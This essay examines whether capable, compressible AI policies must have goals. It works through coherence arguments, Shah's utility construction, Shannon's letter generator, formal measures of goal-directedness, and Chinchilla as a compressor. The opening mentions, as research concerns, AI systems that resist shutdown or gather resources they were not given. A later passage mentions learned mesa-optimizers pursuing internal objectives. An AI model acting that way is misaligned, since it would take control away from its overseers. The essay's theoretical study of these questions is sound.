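# Predictive and imitative models as compressible policies without goals of their own

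## Why a policy that can be built was expected to look goal-directed

In the theory of artificial agents, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of inputs. Chess programs, thermostats and chatbots all have policies. AI safety researchers have long argued over whether a highly capable policy must also have a goal, because many worries about advanced AI, such as that it will resist shutdown or gather resources it wasn't given, are about systems that pursue goals.

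One argument that such a policy must look goal-directed is based on the length of its description. No machine can store a separate response for every situation it might meet, so any policy that can be built has a description far shorter than the full list of its responses. The short descriptions of capable behaviour that come to mind tend to include a goal, such as "the program tries to checkmate its opponent" or "the robot heads for the exit". The main proposed counterexample is systems that predict or imitate, including the language models underneath chatbots. Their behaviour may also have a short description, but as a model of some body of data rather than as the pursuit of an outcome.

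### A robot in a maze

Suppose a robot in a maze of 20 by 20 squares can move north, south, east or west, and for now its only input is the square it stands on. The most literal way to write down its policy is a lookup table with one entry for each possible history. Here that means 400 entries. Each entry needs 2 bits to pick one of four moves, so the table takes 800 bits.

A rule can also specify the same behaviour: step to the neighbouring square with the shortest remaining path to the exit. A program that applies this rule, with the map of the maze as input, might well take more than 800 bits and so save no space on this small maze. But on a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, the table needs 2 million bits, while the program stays the same length.

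The description length of something is the number of bits needed to specify it. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people use the shortest description they know, which gives only an upper bound. A policy is compressible if its description is much shorter than its lookup table.

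Nearly every possible policy is a jumble that can't be compressed much. The 400-square maze allows 4^400 = 2^800 different tables, but fewer than 2^700 programs are shorter than 700 bits. So fewer than one policy in 2^100 (about 10^30) has a description more than 100 bits shorter than its table.

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or history, and a maximizer tries to make that number large. For the maze, it could be 1 for reaching the exit, minus a little for every step. Goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions for their expected effect on some preferred outcome, and adapting when circumstances change. Adapting matters because the table and the path-finding rule produce the same moves in an unchanged maze. If somebody blocks a corridor and updates the map, the path-finder goes round, while the robot with the table walks into the obstruction. The AI safety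 researcher Rohin Shah (2018) gives a similar example from noughts and crosses in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One player searches the game tree, another looks its moves up, and both play perfectly until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching player is still optimal, but the one using the table now loses to almost anyone.

### Every policy maximizes something

Defining "goal-directed" as "maximizes a utility function" would be convenient, and a family of results known as coherence arguments seems to support doing so. Roughly, according to these arguments, if an agent's choices violate certain axioms, some other strategy would do better in at least one situation and never do worse. A very capable agent should therefore look, from outside, like an expected utility maximizer, and many people think such maximizers are dangerous.

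Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) breaks this chain with a construction that takes one line. Pick any policy whatever. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so it perfectly maximizes U. For example, a robot that drives into the same wall forever perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards driving into that wall.

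Shah points to an earlier version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 DeepMind research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues. The paper uses it constructively, to show that some reward function exists whose optimal policy behaves as the user intends. This function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, the set of all histories that count as acceptable behaviour.

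Shah's step-by-step rule works if episodes never end, but it can fail if they do. A maze robot whose policy leads to the exit could score higher by departing from the policy once, because it would lose one point but stay in the maze and keep collecting points indefinitely. Basing the reward on membership in H prevents this, since one departure puts the history outside H and the reward stays at zero from then on.

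Either way, "maximizes a utility" no longer rules anything out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. A program for U needs only the policy and a few extra bits to compare an action with the policy's choice, and picking the action that scores 1 recovers the policy from U. The two therefore have the same Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. U only restates the policy, so it doesn't help predict what the robot will do in a corridor nobody has watched it enter.

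The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best known of the results behind coherence arguments, does have content, and it can be read as a statement about compression. With N outcomes, a list of which one the agent picks from each pair has N(N−1)/2 entries. If the agent's choices obey the axioms, the list can be replaced by N numbers, one utility per outcome, which also determine every choice among gambles. This is a real saving when the outcomes are few and coarse. When an "outcome" is an entire history of the universe, N is the number of histories, and the list of utilities is as unwieldy as the lookup table. Requiring utilities to attach only to snapshots of the world would exclude a good deal of behaviour, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences take that form.

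Shah argues only against inferring goals from intelligence alone. He does not dispute that people may well build goal-directed systems on purpose because such systems are useful. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts his logic but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the coherence arguments still imply pressure toward such behavior.

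### The argument from physical size

In the comments under Shah's post, one of the reward-modeling paper's authors gave a different reply that doesn't rely on coherence. Shah's construction covers every policy, and nearly all policies over histories are effectively random. Nobody can build those, because each amounts to a lookup table larger than the physical universe.

Suppose the maze robot has four touch sensors, one per side, each reporting wall or no wall, so there are 16 possible readings per step. If the policy may depend on everything the robot has sensed so far, its table has up to 16^70 entries by the seventieth step. That is about 2 × 10^84, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The numbers are even larger for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different passages of 100 tokens.

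So every policy that runs on real hardware is compressible. This seems to me beyond dispute, but it only means that the policy has a description much shorter than the table. The description can still be long. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has a description of 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is tiny compared with 10^470 table entries but leaves room for an enormous number of ad hoc rules.

The reply also claimed, more boldly but with some hedging, that real general intelligence requires goal-directed behaviour, given the physical limits of the world. It supported this with an analogy, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, about an agent that behaves as if it understood mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent is harder to build than a correct one, because the facts of arithmetic depend on one another and it needs extra machinery to keep the one error from spreading to the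 rest. Perhaps behaviour that serves no consistent end is hard to build for the same reason.

Shah answered that the analogy concerns beliefs, and that one can expect a capable system's beliefs to be logically coherent without expecting the system to have a goal. He also brought up a robot that twitches at random, which is easy to build, though he agreed with the broader point about size.

Much of what follows depends on the distinction between beliefs and goals. Pressure towards short descriptions clearly favours a compact model of the world over a collection of unrelated facts. Whether it also favours a compact preference about the world is a separate question, and a system that only predicts would be the natural place to look for such a model without such a preference.

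Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, named the bolder claim and treated it as a likely source of many disagreements in the field. The claim is that intelligences tend to become more "rational", in the sense of acting for consequences, as they learn and reflect. Steve Omohundro had argued for this in 2008. Krueger thinks Omohundro's argument assumes a system that is already rational enough, in which case it would not show that a system without goals would acquire them.

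### Goals as short descriptions

*Goals and short descriptions* (2020), a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to supply that step by treating a goal as a way to compress a policy. It starts with a set of possible actions, a set O of possible observations, and some data D about the environment, such as the map of a maze. A deterministic policy π is then a lookup table, written as a string with one action for each observation. Most such tables have no pattern to compress, so the complexity of π given D is about |O|, the number of observations, times the bits per action.

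Now take a policy that comes out of reinforcement learning, that is, out of training that strengthens whatever earns reward. The post writes it as

π = RL(p(D)),

where p is a procedure that reads the environment data and returns a reward function, and RL is the learning algorithm that turns the reward function into behaviour. In the maze, p finds the exit on the map, gives it a reward of 1, and gives every other square the same small penalty. Anyone who has p, RL and the map can regenerate the whole policy, so the complexity of π given D is at most the length of p plus the length of RL, plus a constant. Neither grows with the maze. In a large maze the total is tiny beside |O|, and the same p works in the next maze as well.

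A reward function that assigns unrelated values to the squares gives no such saving, because it takes about as many bits to write down as the table it would replace. The same is true of Shah's U when the policy it copies has no regular pattern. Any policy can be written as RL(r) with a suitably contrived reward r, as the post acknowledges, so the post's test is how long r is. This is an improvement on asking whether such an r exists, because the answer to that is always yes, whereas length is a matter of degree. Later work on formal measures built on the idea. For instance, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021) rules out any goal more complex than the policy it is meant to explain.

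The post warns that if p compresses the environment into a goal and RL decompresses the goal into a policy, a small error in the compressed part can become an arbitrarily large error in the behaviour. It also notes that training might find goals unprompted, because a search that favours short programs is more likely to settle on a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which is a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective.

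A discussion under the post raised a complication. Suppose, with invented but plausible sizes, that 50,000 bytes of code train a chess program whose neural network occupies a billion bytes, and that the test for checkmate takes 100 bytes. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the trained player's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because the player can be described as running the training code for a year and then playing with the resulting network. That description contains the goal of checkmate, but it describes how the player was produced. The network itself may work by recognizing positions without searching for anything, and the description doesn't show whether it does.

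*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring simple explanations is not enough to determine what an imperfect agent wants. Inferring this also requires normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. So a goal found in a short description of a system is evidence about the system, but it may be the wrong goal or one of several that fit.

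### Short, aimless and useless

Even if this argument is correct, it shows only that simple goals yield compressible policies. The expectation about real AI systems assumes the converse, that compressible policies have goals, which is not true in general.

The policy "always take action A" is about as short as a policy can be, and it was immediately raised as an objection to the 2020 post. The post's author agreed that such an agent is not goal-directed, mainly because it does nothing to make sure it can still take action A if something goes wrong. The author also suggested that a goal like this is too local, since it concerns only the agent's own output. Both points seem right, and they imply that goal-directedness depends on more than how short a policy is.

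Shah's 2018 post had already listed three aimless agents: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a policy filled in at random for every history. Their policies differ greatly in length. The randomly filled policy is one of the jumbles, and the physical-size argument rules it out because nobody can store a fixed random answer for every history. The twitching robot also acts randomly, but it draws its randomness afresh at each step, so its policy is short. Shah later specified the robot as a random number generator wired to the motors, which makes its policy "every action equally likely, whatever has happened", and that fits in one line.

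So compressible, aimless policies exist and are easy to build, but they are useless. In the maze, the fixed-action robot drives into a wall and stays there, and the twitching one reaches the exit only by chance. Shah anticipated this worry and answered that an aimless agent could in principle be intelligent, if it contained an accurate model of the future that had no influence on its actions. He accepted that nobody would build such an agent. The example also doesn't help with the present question, because a policy is only behaviour, so the shortest description of this agent's policy would leave out the unused model and describe only the twitching.

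The claim worth testing is therefore narrower than the one in the comments. It says that the shortest description of a competent policy, meaning one that does well at something difficult across many situations, always contains a goal. A counterexample must be a competent policy that has no goal and whose description is short in some stronger sense than "smaller than the universe".

### Predictors and imitators

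Next-token predictors are the obvious candidates. These models are trained to give probabilities for the next piece of a sequence; for text, a token is a word or part of one. Training usually penalizes them by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4.

Average log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities equal those of the source it predicts. Suppose a source emits heads 70% of the time. A model that says 70% loses 0.88 bits per flip on average, while a model that says 90% loses 1.10, because it takes a large loss whenever tails comes up. A predictor that earned a point for each correct guess would instead call heads every time. The ideal predictor under log loss has the source's distribution as its policy, which can be described as "whatever this source would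 do next" without mentioning a preferred outcome.

Low log loss is an objective for the training process, much as checkmate was for the chess program's 50,000 bytes of code. But ordinary training scores each prediction against text that already exists. The model's output can't change what the next word was, so the penalty doesn't depend on any future outcome that the model could steer towards. Whether the trained model picks up such an aim anyway has to be checked case by case.

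A predictor can generate behaviour if one samples a token from its probabilities, feeds that token back in as input, and repeats. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. An imitation learner is likewise a model trained to predict a demonstrator's actions and then used to act. A language model that has had only prediction training is called a base model. Post-training, a later stage that includes reinforcement learning, turns the base model into an assistant or agent.

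With imitation, the goal reappears in the description of the demonstrators. A model trained on recordings of people walking to the exit of many mazes will tend to walk to the exit. Its policy can be described without a goal, as "moves as these people would", but the shortest description of how these people move is surely that they are heading for the exit. In his *Intuitions* post, Shah first held that an agent which looks goal-directed only because it is looking at some other agent is not goal-directed itself. In a later comment he withdrew that label but kept the distinction, saying that it still matters whether an AI system pursues goals that other agents have. Some writers similarly treat a language model as a simulator and attribute any goals to the characters it portrays.

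Whether a given predictor or imitator is a true counterexample then turns on three questions:

1. What is the shortest known description of its policy?
2. Does that description contain a goal?
3. If it does, whose goal is it: the system's own, or that of somebody whose behaviour the system models?

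## A letter-by-letter text generator described with and without a goal

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, presents a series of imitations of English, each using more of the language's statistics than the one before. The alphabet has 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space. The crudest imitation draws every symbol with equal probability. A later one, the subject of this section, draws each symbol with probabilities that depend on the two before it. This next-token predictor is so small that anyone can check every claim about it with a calculator. Its output begins "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS GROCID PONDENOME".

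Shannon produced the text by hand, using a book. For the version that looks back one letter, he picked a letter at random, turned to another page, read until that letter appeared, and copied down the letter after it. Then he turned to a new page and searched for the letter he had just copied. The two-letter version works the same way, except that the search is for the last pair of letters.

A program would store the probabilities in a table. There are 27² = 729 possible pairs, and each pair has 27 probabilities that add up to 1, so only 26 of them need to be stored. The table therefore holds 729 × 26 = 18,954 numbers, which at 10 bits each take 189,540 bits, or about 24 kilobytes. This is an upper bound on the description length, since many triples of letters never occur in English and a more efficient encoding could skip them.

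The corresponding lookup table, which Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), has 27 columns for the next letter and 27^N rows, one for every possible sequence of N preceding letters. With N = 100, it has about 10^143 rows. For the two-letter generator, only 729 of these rows are distinct, which is why 24 kilobytes are enough.

This policy is extremely compressible but not very competent. Guessing among 27 equally likely symbols leaves 4.76 bits of uncertainty per letter, and Shannon estimated that knowing the two preceding letters reduces this to about 3.1. When he had a person guess letters with the help of statistical tables, the first guess was right 36 times in 100 given two preceding letters and 80 times in 100 given a hundred. He estimated the uncertainty of English with such long contexts at around one bit per letter. The generator is therefore too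 weak to be the competent counterexample needed for the argument. It is useful here because one can write out both kinds of description in full, with a goal and without, and compare them.

### Why a plain maximizer doesn't fit

To describe the generator without a goal, it is enough to give the table and an instruction to draw each letter from the right row. Describing it with a goal requires a utility function whose maximizer behaves like the generator.

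Shah's one-line construction doesn't supply a goal for the generator, because it gives a point to the single action a policy takes, and the generator may take any of several. Other utility functions also fall short. The expected utility of a random draw is a weighted average of the letters' utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Drawing at random is therefore optimal only if all the letters that might come up are tied for best. But then any other mixture of those letters would be just as good, so the utility function can't explain why the generator draws E six times as often as O.

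One natural way to give the generator a goal is to reward it for likely text. Let p(a|s) be the probability in Shannon's table that letter a follows the pair s, and let the reward for typing a be log p(a|s). By the definition of entropy, the generator's average reward is −3.1 bits per letter. A program that types THE and a space over and over gets a higher average reward if the four probabilities involved have a geometric mean above 2^−3.1, or about 0.12, as they surely do in English. A program that maximized this reward would therefore get stuck in a loop of very probable letters and never write anything like Shannon's sample.

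### A maximizer with a bonus for randomness

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from behaviour, often use a different kind of maximizer, called an entropy-regularized agent. It maximizes its reward plus a bonus for unpredictability equal to the entropy of its choice at each step. With the reward log p, this agent reproduces the generator exactly.

The derivation is short. Let π(a|s) be the probability with which the agent types a after the pair s. With natural logarithms and a bonus of weight 1, the step contributes

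Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − log π(a|s) ],

where the sum runs over the 27 symbols. Setting r(s,a) = log p(a|s) turns this into

Σ π(a|s) log [ p(a|s) / π(a|s) ] = −KL(π‖p).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so each step contributes at most zero, and exactly zero only if π = p.

The agent also has to consider later steps, since the letter it types now determines the next pair. In general its best policy is

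π(a|s) ∝ exp( r(s,a) + future value after typing a ).

But here the best achievable future value from every pair is zero, because the most each later step can contribute is zero. The future term drops out, leaving π ∝ exp(log p) = p.

Suppose, with invented numbers and only three letters, that E follows TH with probability 0.6, A with 0.3 and O with 0.1. The rewards are then −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and three possible policies do as follows:

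| Policy after TH | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always type E | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| All three equally often | −1.34 | 1.10 | −0.24 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Always typing E earns the most reward but forgoes the bonus, and copying the table gets the highest total.

The match requires every probability to be above zero, because an entropy-regularized agent never rules an action out, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. Many triples will never appear in Shannon's book, so their estimated probability is zero, and log 0 is minus infinity. Giving those triples a tiny probability solves this with almost no effect on the text.

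### The goal contains the whole table

The generator maximizes reward plus entropy, where the reward function is Shannon's table with a logarithm applied to each entry. Storing the reward function takes the same 18,954 numbers as storing the table, and the description with a goal must also include the maximization rule, so it is slightly longer than the description without one.

A different reward might conceivably be shorter, since log p is not the only one that works. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that for any policy with positive probabilities, one can choose the value of each state freely, and exactly one reward function then yields that policy with those values. For the generator, whose states are the 729 pairs, these rewards are

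r(s,a) = log p(a|s) + v(s) − γ v(s′),

where v is any function of the pair, s′ is the new pair after typing a, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the future. Setting v to zero gives log p back. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the equivalent result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and builds the whole set of rewards from a vector that lists the logarithm of every action probability in every state.

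None of these rewards can be much shorter than the table, because a fixed program can compute the policy p from any of them. If p takes 20 kilobytes to write down, so does every reward in the family, give or take the length of that program.

For the maze robot, the same relation favoured the goal, because "reward the exit" is a short rule. Nobody knows a similarly short rule for English letter frequencies. Shannon's book was written with many aims, and in principle one could derive the frequencies from a model of English speakers and what they want to say, but that model would be far longer than 24 kilobytes. The table is the shortest known description of the generator, and it contains no goal, either the generator's own or that of anyone who wrote the book.

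Several researchers have tried to turn this sort of comparison into general measures of goal-directedness. The generator is a convenient test of three of these measures because one can work out most of the answers by hand.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between explaining a system by its mechanics and explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put the two explanations in competition. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a reward function together with a policy that mostly maximizes it. The method then has three steps:

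1. Average the predictions of many possible devices, giving each one a prior weight. Do the same for many possible agents.
2. Compute how probable the observed behaviour is under each of the two averages.
3. Start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule to get the probability that the system is an agent.

The experiments use a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. There are four agent explanations of its moves, one for each balloon it might be trying to reach. In the device explanations, each move depends on the previous move and the cell in front. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was more probable. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was far more probable. When it moved at random for 100 steps, the device explanation had a probability of 0.92, although neither explanation predicted its moves better than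 chance.

Orseau and colleagues describe their devices as essentially a Markov model of order 2, meaning that the next output depends on two pieces of recent context. Shannon's generator is such a model. Given enough text, the device average will learn the generator's probability table and need about 3.1 bits to encode each letter.

The agents do worse because they are ε-greedy, which means they take one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise choose uniformly among the rest. Suppose the reward makes the most likely letter after each pair the best one. Based on Shannon's guessing experiment, that letter comes up about 36% of the time. Specifying whether it came up takes 0.94 bits on average, and in the other 64% of cases, picking out one of the remaining 26 symbols takes a further 4.70 bits. The total is 3.95 bits per letter. A more contrived reward that makes the four most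 likely letters tie for best lowers this to about 3.4, which is still worse than the device. At a difference of 0.3 bits per letter, a few thousand letters beyond the learning period would produce odds of more than 2^900 to 1 in favour of "device".

This conclusion depends on the assumption that agents are ε-greedy. If we also allow entropy-regularized agents with any reward function, the agent with reward log p gives every possible text exactly the same probability as the best device does. No amount of text can then distinguish the two, so the prior weights alone determine the answer.

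That result is sensitive to the choice of prior, as the paper discusses. If the prior weights programs only by length, any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding an interpreter of fixed length. Penalizing devices for computing time as well prevents this, but it can make everything look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on reward functions. The reward log p would then count as about 380,000 bits, and the generator would again be classified as a device.

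### Kosoy's definition: how hard the goal is to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a definition that handles contrived goals differently. It calls a policy goal-directed if every policy that achieves the goal equally well is much more complex than the goal. Kosoy's measure of complexity counts computation as well as program length. Kolmogorov complexity counts only length, and it fails here, again because a fixed program can compute the best policy from the goal and the agent's beliefs.

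Let C be a cost that combines the length of a program with charges for the time and memory it uses. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some utility function U and some beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that scores at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D + C(U) + g.

Here D is a charge for how far the beliefs ζ depart from a default prior. In words, doing as well as π must cost at least g bits more than stating what π is trying to do. Chess presumably meets this condition with a large g, because the rules and the aim of checkmate fit into a few thousand bits, while any program that plays like a grandmaster needs a great deal more code or computation. (Kosoy later noted that a version without the charges for computation also works, because the default prior is uncomputable.)

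Shannon's generator has no input except the letters it has already produced. There is only one possible environment, so D is zero and everything depends on U. If U is the total of log p over the text, it takes about 190,000 bits to state, because it contains the table. A program that types THE forever scores higher on U than the generator does, and it takes perhaps a hundred bits. So g would have to be about −190,000, which is about as clear a failure as the definition allows.

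Changing the utility doesn't make the generator goal-directed. For any utility U that adds up a reward for each letter given the preceding pair, some optimal policy always types the same letter after the same pair. Listing one letter for each of the 729 pairs takes about 3,500 bits. Ignoring the small amount of computation needed to run the policy, g can never exceed that figure, and the bits needed to state U lower it further. A utility that depends on longer stretches of text could be harder to satisfy, but the generator uses only the last two letters, so it could do well on such a utility only where longer-range structure happens to follow from pairs.

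The log p construction fails here for two reasons. First, the utility's description is as long as the policy's. Second, sampling from p is optimal for this utility only with an entropy bonus, which Kosoy's framework doesn't include. Without the bonus, a maximizer would choose the most probable text instead of sampling.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) includes the bonus for randomness in its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). This makes the generator more likely to qualify as goal-directed under MEG than under the other two measures.

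1. Choose which variables are the system's decisions and which variables its utility may depend on.
2. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, take the most random policy that reaches it. In step-by-step decision problems these policies have the same exponential form as above, with a number β multiplying the value of each action. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play.
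3. Find the β whose policy best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is −0.50 in natural logarithms, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. If the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest over a class of utility functions.

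The result for the generator depends almost entirely on the first step. In a hypothetical example, the letters go to an electronic door, which opens if the letter after TH is E. The invented probability of E is still 0.6, but all 27 symbols are available.

| What the utility may depend on | The generator's score in bits |
|---|---|
| The letters it types | 1.66 per letter |
| Tomorrow's weather | 0 |
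| A door that opens on E after TH | 1.90 for that choice |
| The same door, reset to open on Z after TH | 0.05 for that choice |

If the utility can depend on the letters themselves, the reward log p is allowed, and with β = 1 it predicts the generator perfectly. The score is then 4.76 − 3.1 = 1.66 bits per letter, or 35% of the maximum. Shannon called this percentage redundancy, which is one minus the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest entropy its alphabet allows. MEG therefore measures how predictable the generator is when applied to the generator's own text. A program that types A forever would get the full 4.76 bits. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utilities is rich enough, and they write that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

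The paper proves that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect, so the weather scores zero. This is the right answer, and the theorem also applies to the book from which Shannon took his letters.

In the door example, the utility depends on something outside the text that the text affects. The best-fitting policy types E with probability 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 26 symbols. Its average log loss is 2.85 bits, against 4.75 for a uniform guess, so the generator scores 1.90 bits even though it has nothing to do with doors. If the owner resets the door to open on Z, which the table never allows after TH, the score falls to log₂(27/26), or about 0.05 bits. It isn't zero because the measure also counts reliably avoiding an outcome. A typist who wanted the door open would switch from E to Z and score 4.75 bits both times.

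MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by not letting the utility depend on the system's actions. They mention a penalty on complex utilities as an alternative, which is closer to Kosoy's approach. Either remedy rules out log p as the generator's utility. But only the penalty takes description length into account, and excluding the actions still gives 1.90 bits for the door, because a coincidence between the door and English spelling looks like a purpose.

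### Whether the answer lies in the observer

These results seem to support the objection in Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score reflects only the fit between a system and the formal framework chosen to model it. Depending on the framework, the same 24 kilobytes above counted as a device, were about equally likely to be a device or an agent, or scored anywhere from 0 to 1.90 bits of goal-directedness.

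Much of the argument is that goals are vague. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or something yellow, and its behaviour in one maze fits all of these. In another example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, and whether the mouse was pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the options. Modelling two mice that compete for the same cheese requires assumptions from game theory about what each believes about the other, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

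The paper also argues that looking inside the system does not settle whether it has a goal. It reports an experiment in which up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and classifiers were then trained to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the networks were tiny and the classifiers saw only raw weights, and the paper acknowledges that the choice of classifier may explain the result. The result does illustrate that systems with the same aim can look quite different inside.

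Proponents of the measures concede part of this. Orseau and colleagues call the question observer-relative from the start, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. One reply is that evidence limits how much observers can disagree. Suppose someone starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ε-greedy agent that uses 3.95 bits per letter, and the parameters of both that agent and the device are already set. The device gains 0.85 bits on the agent with each letter, so the odds are about even after a dozen letters. But this reply fails in the case that matters here, because the device and the entropy-regularized agent with reward log p always predict the same text, so no text can provide evidence for one over the other.

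A better reply is to change the circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions may separate true goals from spurious ones, since a true goal should still predict behaviour after the situation changes. Before the owner resets the door, "wants the door open" is a fair summary of what the generator does after TH. After the reset, the summary is useless because the generator keeps typing E, which observers can see even if they don't share a framework.

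Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that the observer also chooses the intervention. That is true, and it may matter a good deal for a complicated system, because a language model might respond to one change and ignore another. But the choice makes no difference for this generator, whose probabilities depend only on the last two letters. It will not adjust to any change in the world outside its text.

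If someone replaces the last two letters with another pair, the generator soon produces text with its usual statistics again. This recovery could be mistaken for persistence towards a target, but Shannon's other artificial languages also recover, including one that he built from three letters and a made-up table. Shannon classes them all as ergodic, which roughly means that their long-run statistics don't depend on where they start. The supposed target is just the statistics that the table produces, so describing it requires the table.

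The disagreement is smaller than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to state their assumptions prominently and to use the measures only where those assumptions fit, but they do not claim that the measures are fundamentally misguided. As an alternative, they propose watching systems in realistic simulations for features such as persistence and causal intervention, which is close to what resetting the door does. Their objection rules out treating a single score as a fact about a system in isolation. It does not affect the comparison of lengths, because the goal log p has to include the generator's whole table in every programming language.

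## Chinchilla as a file compressor: how short a language model's description is

Shannon's letter generator can be described in 24 kilobytes without reference to a goal, but it predicts English too poorly to count as a competent policy. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, predicts English far better. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Whether that is a short description depends on what one counts, and the clearest way to compare the options is to treat the model as a file compressor.

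### From probabilities to a compressed file

Any model that gives probabilities for the next token can compress text without loss using arithmetic coding. This method represents a text as an interval of numbers between 0 and 1. Each token shrinks the interval to a fraction of its previous width equal to the token's probability, and the compressed file is a binary number that identifies the final interval.

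Suppose the text is "the cat sat down", with one token per word and invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the earlier tokens | Log loss in bits | Interval so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 to 0.5 |
| cat | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| sat | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| down | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

At each step, the tokens that didn't occur take up the rest of the interval, in an order the sender and receiver have agreed on. The final interval's width is 0.04, the product of the four probabilities, and −log₂ 0.04 is 4.64 bits, the sum of the four log losses. The binary digits 00111 stand for the numbers from 0.21875 to 0.25, which all lie inside the final interval, so the compressed text is 5 bits long.

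A receiver with the same model can reverse the process. The number 0.21875 falls in the stretch for "the", so that is the first token. The receiver then uses the model to compute the probabilities after "the", finds the number in the stretch for "cat", and repeats this until it has recovered all four tokens.

Rounding adds at most 2 bits to the whole file, however long it is, so the file's length is almost exactly the summed log loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that training a language model on log loss amounts to training it to compress. A compressor can also serve as a predictor if each possible next character is given a probability that halves for every bit it adds to the compressed file. The common compression program gzip therefore also provides a next-character policy, which takes up a few kilobytes and has no goal, though the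 text it generates is gibberish.

### What Chinchilla could compress in 2023

Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla and several other compressors on three one-gigabyte files: the start of a 2006 dump of English Wikipedia, greyscale patches of photographs, and recordings of people reading audiobooks. The language models received each file in chunks of 2,048 bytes and started afresh with each chunk. In the figures below, the conventional programs compressed each file whole. Figures are compressed size as a percentage of the original.

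| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the compressor's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, used by 7zip | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

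Chinchilla's 8.3% on Wikipedia is about 0.66 bits per character. The letter generator needs about 3.1 bits per letter, and Shannon estimated the uncertainty of English at around one bit per letter. Chinchilla is a competent predictor, though this comparison somewhat overstates its ability, because the Wikipedia file contains a lot of predictable markup and Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

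The results for images and speech are more surprising, because Chinchilla was trained on text. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it must have picked up the regularities of each chunk from the part it had already processed. The small network could not do this, and its compressed images took up more than twice the space of the originals. Chinchilla's policy is thus broader than a set of statistics about English, since it adapts its predictions to whatever source seems to be producing the input.

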